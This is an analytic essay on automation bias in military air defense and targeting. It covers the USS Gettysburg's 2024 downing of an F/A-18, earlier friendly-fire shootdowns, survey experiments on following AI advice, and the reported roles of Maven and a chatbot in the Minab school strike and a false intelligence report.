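The cockpits also give pilots different feedback. When the automatic throttle changes engine power, the levers move in a Boeing but stay still in an Airbus. A Boeing pilot with a hand on the levers can feel the change, while an Airbus pilot has to notice it on the instruments.

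Kahn and colleagues use this contrast to argue that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users, and that each design philosophy has its own risks. A pilot who knows that software prevents stalls has good reason to rely on it, which is dangerous if the protection stops working. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot and stall protection disconnected. One pilot kept pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The stall warning also went silent when the measured airspeed fell below the range the computers treated as valid, and it came back when the pilot correctly, but briefly, lowered the nose.

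Nobody can be sure that he was counting on the protection, so the accident is better evidence about confusing feedback than about automation bias. Boeing's emphasis on the pilot's authority did not prevent confusion either. The 737 MAX had software, MCAS, that could push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals before the first of two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, so the first crew had no reason to know about the software they were struggling against.

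We cannot tell from these accidents which philosophy leads to less over-reliance, because the aircraft differ in many other ways and fatal crashes are rare. Kahn and colleagues recommend that designers follow one philosophy consistently and clearly explain any departure to existing users, especially in systems likely to be upgraded. For example, a sailor may have learned that a hostile symbol means a shipmate has examined the track. If an upgrade lets software assign the same symbol, he may trust it because he still believes a shipmate has examined the track.

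## Why did USS Gettysburg fire on its own carrier's fighters, and how do other shootdowns compare?

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected, and the second narrowly missed the other jet. The cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the area.

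The Gettysburg was an Aegis cruiser like the Vincennes, but it had newer equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft. The Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026), an Indian research institute, notes that everyone involved had Link 16 and Mode 5, an encrypted form of IFF newer than the Tornado's Mode 4.

Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw the Navy's 152-page command investigation, according to Marine Corps Times. The Navy released it with many redactions on 4 December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a shipmate is about to make a mistake. This summary omits the equipment faults that the investigators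 described in detail.

### Weeks of faults and little time together

Two systems, IFF and Link 16, should have marked the jets as friendly. Over Link 16, each aircraft broadcasts its position and identity in a message called precise participant location and identification. A ship that receives this message doesn't have to query the aircraft or guess its identity from its course and speed.

Both systems had been unreliable for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of IFF faults. Some IFF data on the screens were out of date, and Mode 5 replies sometimes failed to appear. Replies also failed to match tracks from a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. These faults came and went, which makes them harder to guard against than a permanent failure, because an operator who sees a correct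 reply has some reason to think the system has recovered.

Link 16 on the cruiser had also gone down repeatedly in the days and hours before the shootdown. Marine Corps Times reported that the strike group had done little about the IFF faults. A Navy official later told reporters that the IFF problem involved Aegis software and was not limited to cruisers. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failures contributed, but it also describes an IFF malfunction and a radar fault. The statement can be true only if "mechanical" excludes electronics and software.

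The cruiser and the carrier had also had little practice working together. The Gettysburg operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. A shortage of refueling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. One strike group official told investigators that two days gave them no chance to find out what did not work and try something else. The Gettysburg rejoined the carrier in the Red Sea about three days before the shootdown and was in charge of air defense for the whole group.

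### The night of the strikes

On the evening of 21 December, the Truman's aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air-defense briefing, but the air and missile defense commander had not fully approved it, and some units never received it. The Gettysburg filled that role but had taken no part in planning the strikes. According to the investigators, members of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. A return plan normally sets out routes and procedures, so a crew that knows it can often recognize a friendly aircraft by its behavior.

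The strike aircraft took off at about 5 p.m. GMT. Link 16 failed at about 6 p.m. and came back shortly after 9 p.m., more than two hours before the cruiser fired, so the outage alone cannot explain the mistake. However, the investigators listed a problem with the Link 16 position messages among the ship's deficiencies.

The Houthis responded sooner than the Americans expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, the Gettysburg's commander, told investigators that the reassignment surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern. He therefore knew that the original plan no longer described which aircraft were in the air.

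The cruiser's combat information center changed watch as the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the new operators did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning. WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025) reports that some watchstanders had been on duty for more than nine hours. They may have been too tired to explain earlier events to the operators who had missed them.

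The Gettysburg's own helicopter was also landing, and the crew reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the missile launches. An E-2D Hawkeye, a carrier-based radar plane that could have filled the gap, had radar trouble. The gap may have deprived the crew of useful evidence. A crew that has tracked an aircraft for 20 minutes has seen where it came from and how it has behaved. An aircraft first detected near the ship has no such history, and neither does a newly detected missile. Press accounts do not establish when the cruiser's radar first detected the two jets, so the loss of evidence is only an inference.

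Some radio messages went unacknowledged as the aircraft returned, and watchstanders on the Gettysburg came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed. But a Super Hornet that had been serving as an aerial tanker was still on its way back, followed by another jet it had just refueled. Both appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown."

### How an unknown contact became a missile

"Unknown" is a correct label for an aircraft that a crew cannot identify. But the crew believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, so an unknown object flying toward the ships during a missile attack seemed almost certain to be a missile. In terms of Bayes' rule, the crew had set the base rate of friendly aircraft close to zero, so even fairly good evidence that a contact was friendly would have made little difference.

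The belief that IFF was working also made the lack of replies from the jets misleading. Suppose a contact is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile, and missiles never reply to an IFF query. The table shows how likely the contact is to be friendly when no reply appears.

| Condition of the IFF system | Share of friendly jets whose replies appear | Chance that a silent contact is friendly |
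|---|---|---|
| Working | 98% | 2% |
| Failing half the time | 50% | 33% |
| Not working | 0% | 50% |

When the identification system is broken, the lack of a reply cannot distinguish a friendly jet from a missile. An operator who thinks the system is working will treat the missing reply as strong evidence of an attack. The fault therefore hid the jets' identity and made them look hostile to anyone who did not know about it.

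The investigators wrote that "multiple data points" should have indicated friendly aircraft. Speed may have been one of them, since a jet preparing to land usually flies much more slowly than an anti-ship cruise missile. Press accounts don't list the data points or give the jets' speeds. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes a broader finding that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown.

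### Almost five minutes without a cease-fire

The Gettysburg launched the first missile at 11:25 p.m. GMT. The tanker's crew had been watching the cruiser and at first assumed it was shooting at a drone. They ejected after the missile changed course toward them.

The cruiser fired at the second jet 92 seconds later. The jet's crew had seen the first explosion, and the pilot used the afterburners to speed away. He was about to eject when he saw the missile's motor burn out and decided to wait. The missile passed one to two aircraft lengths behind the jet and exploded in the water. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third Super Hornet, but someone aboard shouted "abort" before the ship fired.

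Signs of the mistake had reached the strike group's staff almost immediately. At 11:25, the staff's lawyer noticed blue symbols, which mark friendly tracks, on what the group had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the staff's battle watch captain did not order the cruiser to hold or cease fire. An order within the first minute and a half could have prevented the second launch. The investigators found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have intervened to stop it.

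The War Zone reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. This is consistent with the finding about the battle watch captain if someone else made the calls. Either way, the group had no quick and reliable way to turn one person's doubt into an order that the cruiser's crew would obey.

The blue symbols also suggest that a display somewhere in the group correctly showed the fighters as friendly at about the time of the first launch. If the Gettysburg's consoles showed the same symbols, its crew overlooked correct data from one part of the system while relying too much on the lack of a signal from another. If they did not, the cruiser and the staff were seeing different information about the same airspace. The public accounts do not settle which of these happened. The remedy would be a more noticeable friendly symbol in the first case and a better network in the second.

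### Which causes were automation bias, and which were overload?

The investigators blamed Hodges most heavily. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that his situational awareness was low and that his team could not help him restore it. They also described failures well beyond his ship. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk from the strike group's poor equipment and limited proficiency.

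Equipment failure explains why the jets had no friendly label, but not why the crew decided they were missiles. A crew that knew both systems were unreliable could have treated the contacts as unidentified and asked the carrier which aircraft were still flying.

The crew's mistaken belief that its equipment worked is the factor closest to automation bias. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators criticized the crew for relying too much on information from the ship's technology. They also wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly. Because other evidence indicated that the aircraft were friendly, the case fits the strict definition of automation bias better than the Tornado shootdown does.

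The fit is still imperfect, because the new operators had not heard about the IFF fault and could hardly allow for it. But multiple watchstanders told investigators that the system failed often, so anyone who knew the ship had reason to ask whether it was working that night. If these operators did not ask, they showed automation complacency. The "sufficient information" was also spread across the whole strike group, and the crew in the Gettysburg's combat information center may have had only part of it.

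The crew fired because the automation did not mark the jets as friendly, and the crew themselves identified the jets as hostile. The case does not fit neatly as an omission error, because the crew did act, or as a commission error, because none of the published findings describes software that classified the jets as missiles or recommended firing.

The evidence for overload is weaker. The crew had been dealing with an attack, a helicopter landing and a change of watch, and the investigators thought that "physiological and psychological factors" may have impaired the watchstanders' understanding. But they also concluded that there was enough time to prevent the shootdown, which counts against the idea that the work exceeded what the crew could do. Fatigue is easier to support, because a tired person can have enough time and still use it badly. To judge whether the operators were overloaded,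 an outsider would need to know how many contacts and radio circuits each one was handling.

Poor coordination accounts for more of the night's failures than either of these. It left the cruiser without a clear plan for the jets' return and the new watch without a warning about IFF. It also left the false belief that everyone had landed uncorrected and delayed the order to stop. An accurate count of airborne jets from the Truman could have shown that belief to be false even with both IFF and Link 16 down. A working IFF system would probably have prevented the launches too, so the ranking depends partly on whether causes are judged by how many failures they explain or by whether fixing one alone would have prevented the launches.

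The Navy redacted the names of those responsible, their punishments and many of the investigators' conclusions, so outsiders cannot see how it divided the blame among the captain, his watch team and the staff who let the second shot happen. Breaking Defense describes the Gettysburg report as the most heavily redacted of the four. It is also unclear why Hodges left. Marine Corps Times reports that the Navy relieved him in January 2025, while The Washington Times describes his departure as the end of a standard two-year tour and notes that the redacted report does not establish whether the Navy fired him.

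### Three other shootdowns

The Gettysburg's crew made their mistake while working with a great deal of automation. Comparing it with other shootdowns helps distinguish errors that came from the automation from errors people make with simpler equipment. In 1994, American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq. In 2020, an Iranian missile unit destroyed a Ukrainian airliner. In March 2026, the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait to friendly fire.

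| Case | What the equipment showed | What the shooter believed | Time available | Check that was missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two US Army Black Hawks, 1994 | No reply in one IFF mode and only a momentary friendly reply in another | The helicopters were Iraqi | About eight minutes after first radar contact | Asking controllers directly about friendly helicopters |
| Ukraine International Flight 752, 2020 | By Iran's account, an aircraft approaching from the wrong direction | A cruise missile was flying toward Tehran | Less than a minute, by Iran's account | Realigning the radar and waiting for permission |
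| Three US F-15Es, 2026 | Undisclosed in the first official accounts | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

### Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The US military investigation found that the helicopters were using an IFF code meant for flights outside the zone, because their crews did not know they had to change it when they entered. The lead fighter pilot also queried them in the encrypted Mode 4, but the friendly reply he received lasted only a moment.

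Controllers on an American AWACS radar plane had earlier tracked the helicopters as friendly, but they did not tell the fighter pilots, who twice reported the contacts to them. The lead pilot then flew past to look and mistook the Black Hawks, which were carrying extra fuel tanks on small wings, for Soviet-built Hind helicopters, a type Iraq used. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied only that he could see two helicopters, and the lead pilot took this as agreement.

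The case shows a weakness in sending a fighter to identify a doubtful contact. A pilot's eyes are a separate source from IFF, but this pilot had already seen his IFF queries fail and had heard nothing from his controllers about friendly helicopters, so he expected to see an enemy when he looked. His wingman could have given a second opinion but never clearly did. The Gettysburg's watch team also lacked forceful backup 30 years later.

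No software classified the Black Hawks or recommended an attack. The pilots had several minutes, and the helicopters were not threatening them. Automation bias and lack of time therefore explain little of this shootdown. It is good evidence that a missing IFF reply and a confident colleague can mislead people under fairly calm conditions.

### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defense unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just taken off, killing all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier, Iran had launched ballistic missiles at bases used by American forces in Iraq, and its air defenses were expecting retaliation. Iran had not closed its airspace to airliners.

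Iran's civil aviation investigators reported in 2021 that the unit had moved its launcher without realigning it to north. This shifted the direction of every contact by about 105 degrees, so an airliner leaving Tehran appeared to be flying toward the city. The operator tried to report the contact to his command center, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the required permission. The investigators reported that less than a minute passed between detection and launch, while a Revolutionary Guard commander had said soon after the shootdown that the operator had ten seconds.

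Canada, which lost many citizens and residents in the disaster, criticized Iran's report for its lack of evidence. If the account of the radar is right, the operator had bad information, and most of the blame lies with whoever set up the unit and whoever decided to leave the airspace open. But a launcher turned the wrong way would not have given him a wrong altitude, so he could in principle have noticed that the supposed cruise missile was climbing steadily, as an airliner does after take-off.

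Like the IFF fault on the Gettysburg, the error in the radar's direction left the equipment producing a picture that looked normal to an operator who did not know about the fault. This problem does not require complicated software, since a crew can create it by parking a launcher at the wrong angle and skipping one step of the set-up.

### F-15Es over Kuwait

The loss of the three F-15Es is much harder to interpret. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that the American and Kuwaiti governments both acknowledged friendly fire but, pending an investigation, gave no details of how it happened. The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18, but according to New Lines Magazine, the general view was that a Kuwaiti Patriot battery was responsible.

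Each version points to a different kind of mistake. A fighter pilot who misidentified the jets might have repeated some of the errors of 1994. A Patriot crew might have trusted a wrong classification, as in 2003, or followed an order from headquarters. Despite the magazine's title, neither an acknowledgment of friendly fire nor the presence of a Patriot battery establishes that AI caused the losses. The Patriot software that misclassified aircraft in 2003 followed fixed rules.

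### Errors that do not need advanced automation

In the 1994, 2020 and 2024 cases, somebody on the shooter's own side, or in the same country, knew what the aircraft was. The AWACS controllers had tracked the Black Hawks, civil controllers had cleared Flight 752 for take-off, and the Truman's crew was waiting for its jets to land. In 1988, controllers on shore also knew which airliner the Vincennes's crew was watching. Each time, the information was within radio range, but the person about to fire did not have it. More accurate identification software would help in some of these cases, and so would a direct line to whoever controls the friendly and civilian traffic, with someone assigned to use it.

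The shooters also had reasons to expect an enemy before they examined the contact. The Iranian operator was waiting for retaliation, and the Gettysburg's crew had been under attack. In 1994, the F-15 pilots thought theirs were the first allied aircraft in the zone that day, and the Gettysburg's crew believed all the jets had landed. Both beliefs seemed to rule out a friendly contact. People can make this mistake without automation, for example when they rely on a printed list of the day's flights.

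Advanced automation does seem to let a single fault spread further. The wrong IFF code in 1994 affected one pair of helicopters, and the misaligned launcher in 2020 misled one unit. But other Aegis ships had the same IFF software problem as the Gettysburg, so a well-trained crew on one of them could also have received no IFF reply from a friendly jet, without having caused the problem.

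## Do people over-rely on AI when choosing military targets?

Besides rule-based software like that in Aegis and Patriot, armed forces now use machine-learning systems to recognize objects in images, rank targets and draft intelligence reports. Researchers have run two survey experiments on how readily people follow an AI's advice when identifying an aircraft. Field evidence comes mainly from the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, and much of it is what unnamed officials told journalists.

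### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to look at pictures of airplanes and decide whether each one belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, a task a junior operator might do. Participants had five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback, then ten test rounds. In the test rounds, the researchers hid parts of the airplane and gave participants 10 seconds to answer in the easier rounds and 7 in the harder ones.

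After most answers, a supposed teammate offered a recommendation, and participants could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested and trained or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed 23 percent of their answers after receiving advice. They did so most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still in testing, however, they changed their answers more often for the AI than for the human. Right and wrong advice were equally common, so the advice should have contradicted about half of all first answers, regardless of the participants' skill. If participants changed their answers only when the adviser disagreed, they did so in nearly half of those cases.

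Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The predicted chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20 percent for people with the lowest scores, 25 percent for those with middling scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. The researchers interpret this as aversion to AI among beginners, over-reliance among people who know a little, and balanced judgment among those who know a lot.

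The switching rates alone do not support that interpretation, because the supposedly balanced group switched less than the supposedly averse one. The rates also count good and bad changes together. Better evidence comes from participants who had done poorly during practice. Among them, the share of changes that corrected a mistake, instead of introducing one, rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. But three-quarters of people scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background that reached 0.86, so the result at the high end is based on a small group.

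The experiment is also a doubtful test of whether people trusted the AI too much. Its advice was right half the time, no better than chance, but participants received feedback only during practice, so they could not easily discover this. Someone who had heard that the system had been tested extensively, and who had only a few seconds to look at a half-hidden airplane, had a sensible reason to follow its advice.

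### West Point cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same test in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. To find out who followed bad advice, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the airplane to check the answer themselves.

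The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all the easier rounds in which the AI gave advice, and the civilians in 9.0 percent. About half of those rounds had correct advice, so the error could not occur in them. The paper also gives figures of 8.3 and 18.2 percent for the same error, which are higher mainly because it divides by a different total.

The higher figures come from a regression, a statistical model that estimates the difference between the groups while adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. The regression uses only the rounds where the advice was wrong. Simple division gives almost the same result.

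| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Times participants followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice, if half the advice was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Share of rounds in which wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |

The rough estimate comes closest to measuring automation bias, because wrong advice cannot mislead a participant who has already chosen the wrong answer. It assumes that people were as accurate during the test as during practice, when cadets got 77 percent right and civilians 52 percent. Time pressure probably lowered the cadets' accuracy in the test, which would raise their figure of 10 percent somewhat. Even so, the gap between cadets and civilians was probably wider than it appears from the published percentages.

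The civilians scored 52 percent in practice, which is close to guessing when there are two possible answers, although they had unlimited time, a clear view of the airplane and feedback. Many may not have understood the task or tried hard. A person who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so some of the civilians' errors may reflect indifference more than trust in AI.

### Did anyone reject good advice?

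Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent. They conclude that people were much more likely to dismiss good advice than to accept bad advice. If so, algorithm aversion would be a larger problem for armed forces than automation bias.

But these percentages are too high to include only real rejections. About half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258, should have had correct advice, and the paper counts 229 of them as aversion. If all 229 were rejections, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong about 89 percent of the time, but they were right 77 percent of the time during practice. The civilian figures have the same problem, with 718 cases of aversion in about 796 rounds.

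The count probably includes everyone who kept their first answer after correct advice. A cadet who identified an airplane as friendly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as averse to AI. The paper describes counting only cases where the advice contradicted the first answer, but its totals don't fit that description. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four-ninths of those rounds came with AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had AI advice of any kind. The paper's total is 516, close to what we would expect if it included rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet.

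The published counts therefore do not show how often either group rejected correct advice, or whether aversion was more common than automation bias. The researchers warn that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

### Why did the cadets do better?

The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is better supported, because it holds in the corrected figures. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and training in AI may explain it. The cadets scored higher on AI background, and they changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both. Cadets also tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than people, while civilians tended to agree.

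Skill is another possible explanation. A person who can identify the airplane needs advice less, and the cadets were much better at the task during practice. Practice scores had no significant effect in the regression, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill. AI background had no significant effect either, which weakens the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets, although some other part of their training may have.

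The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and came from nine countries, while the cadets took it in 2025, after AI chatbots had become widely used. The researchers argue that the three-year gap matters little because identifying an airplane does not depend on knowing about technology. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets they invited completed the survey, for which they received very little course credit. Cadets are also students, so their results may not apply to officers who have spent years with a particular system.

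Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also cite research by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, which found that members of the US military trusted AI in theory but were cautious about how it should be used and overseen. People with cautious views may not act on them, as the students in the 1999 cockpit experiment showed.

Both aircraft experiments tested only commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. Participants always received advice before they could reconsider, so the experiments could not test for omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the AI did not flag it. An omission error may have contributed to more than 150 deaths in the best-documented military case.

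### A school in the target database

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Bloomberg interviewed officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, and the Los Angeles Times ran its account as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The officials described a series of smaller failures, some years old, rather than a single disastrous decision.

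The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. It was still less than 100 yards from a Guard installation, but it had its own website and was active on social media, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible by 2017.

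In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

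The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. The reported age is hard to reconcile with the other dates, because images from early 2019 should have shown the entrances and the play area. The images may have been older than reported, in which case newer ones would have solved the problem. Or they may have shown the changes without anyone recognizing what they meant, in which case newer images might not have helped.

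Before the war, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff entered the school, still listed as a Guard facility, into the Maven Smart System along with other possible targets. It was among the targets recommended for the first day.

Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines more than 150 data sources. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated attack plans. Military Times reports that Maven used Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike.

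Preparing a list of proposed targets once took staff hours, and officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite an Army corps in which 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Savings of that size can also leave people without time to check targets. A list of 1,000 targets is one target for every two people if 2,000 people share the work, but 50 targets each if only 20 do. At half an hour per target, each of those 20 people would need 25 hours for checking. This calculation is only an illustration, because public accounts do not give the number of people who prepared the targets in Iran.

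Two further checks might have caught the mistake. The first, a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm, had become routine but was not mandatory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90 percent across the Pentagon. The team at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, fell from ten people to one. No specialist reviewed the school, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the teams in planning. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

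The second was target vetting, an optional check of the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip this step for the first day of a new campaign, but it remains unclear whether anyone started the vetting.

### Did planners rely too much on Maven?

The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. If the people who handled the school's entry expected this, they made an omission error. They would have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the entry was sound, much as the Gettysburg's crew took the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a missile.

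Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts can be true if Maven worked as designed but its users expected it to do something else. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that before the strike Maven could not reliably do what some personnel expected of it.

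Other sources blame human analysts. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who thought the compound was probably on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would normally recheck such targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed something odd, they could ask for image-analysis software to compare old and new pictures, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

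Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. That claim is speculative, and AI's record on satellite images offers limited support for it. Military Times cites Defense Department data in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Finding a school's website is a different task, though, and software might have done it well if someone had set it up to search for one.

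Human error and over-reliance on AI are compatible explanations. Analysts left a wrong entry in the database, which explains how the school became a possible target. Trust in Maven may explain why planners did not find the error in the final days. But earlier reviews had missed it too, so planners working without Maven might also have approved the target.

Bloomberg does not report how many people expected Maven to catch old data, or whether any of them worked on the school's entry. The officials could not explain where the expectation came from. According to Focus.ua's *Провал розвідки і технологій*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's account, one official involved in the inquiry instead described too much confidence in the intelligence itself. A planner who trusts the database has little reason to check an entry, regardless of which software displays it.

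The evidence for automation bias at Minab is therefore suggestive but incomplete. Contrary evidence existed, as the strict definition requires, and some of it was public, but the analyst's note was not in the database that planners used. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that AI decided by itself to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans make the final decisions about what to strike. But a person can make that decision without examining the evidence behind a recommendation.

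In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding about verification holds whether the planners relied on software, a database or each other.

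The Pentagon's findings could answer more of these questions, but they were still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Egypt Independent reports that, according to members of Congress, the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since.

### A chatbot's mistake in an official format

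In the spring of 2026, during the same war, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The mistake began when an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, a summary of CNN's story, the chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and circulated the report.

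Four of CNN's sources said the military planned to intercept the ship, according to the news agency Report (2026). Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered the error and the use of AI.

The analyst may have shown automation bias, but this depends on what other evidence about the cargo was available. CNN could not learn what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. The officers who received the report, by contrast, were used to trusting documents in that format and apparently did not know that a chatbot had supplied the central claim. Even skeptical readers cannot allow for an AI's errors if they think a person did the analysis. Similarly, a typed label such as "F-14" can appear in a combat information center without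 showing where the identification came from.

Officials familiar with the systems said the US government had no single standard for checking information from AI, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. All these accounts depend on unnamed sources who spoke to CNN, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

### The dispute over Lavender

Israel used a system called Lavender in Gaza to search large databases of suspected combatants and help recommend targets. Early reports claimed that operators had only seconds to judge each recommendation. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, citing a December 2024 Washington Post article, think this is probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders required in a target's identity before an attack.

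These explanations differ on who is responsible. An operator who approves names in seconds may be deferring to the software, or may have no time to do anything else. A commander who accepts a low level of confidence has decided to risk more attacks on the wrong people, and an operator who carefully applies that standard is not showing automation bias. Both explanations could be true, because a lower standard produces more names and leaves the same staff less time to review each one. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin mention the dispute only in a footnote and give no review times of their own, so their judgment does not settle it.

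### A target list and a live track

The Minab and Lavender cases involve target lists, while the crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg judged live tracks. These tasks give people very different chances to catch a mistake.

| | Preparing a target list | Judging a live track |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Often days or longer | Seconds or minutes |
| What sets the deadline | The attacker's own plan | The contact's speed and distance |
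| Risk of waiting | The attacker may lose surprise | The contact may hit the ship or battery |
| Evidence to check | Old and new images, public records, analysts' notes | Radar, IFF, radio calls, other units |
| How long an error can last | Years | Usually minutes |

An air-defense crew that doubts a label may not be able to wait safely. Central Command, however, could have left the school off the first day's list and checked the site before striking it later. The planners were short of time, but the deadline came from their own side's decision, which commanders could in principle have changed.

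Because waiting does less harm here, planners should also demand much stronger evidence. Suppose hitting a civilian building is 99 times as bad as postponing a strike on a military one. By the earlier formula for firing, planners should then attack only if they are more than 99 percent sure of the target. A database entry that nobody had properly checked for years could hardly justify that much confidence. Even if each target on a list of 1,000 had a 99 percent chance of being correct, about ten would be mistakes.

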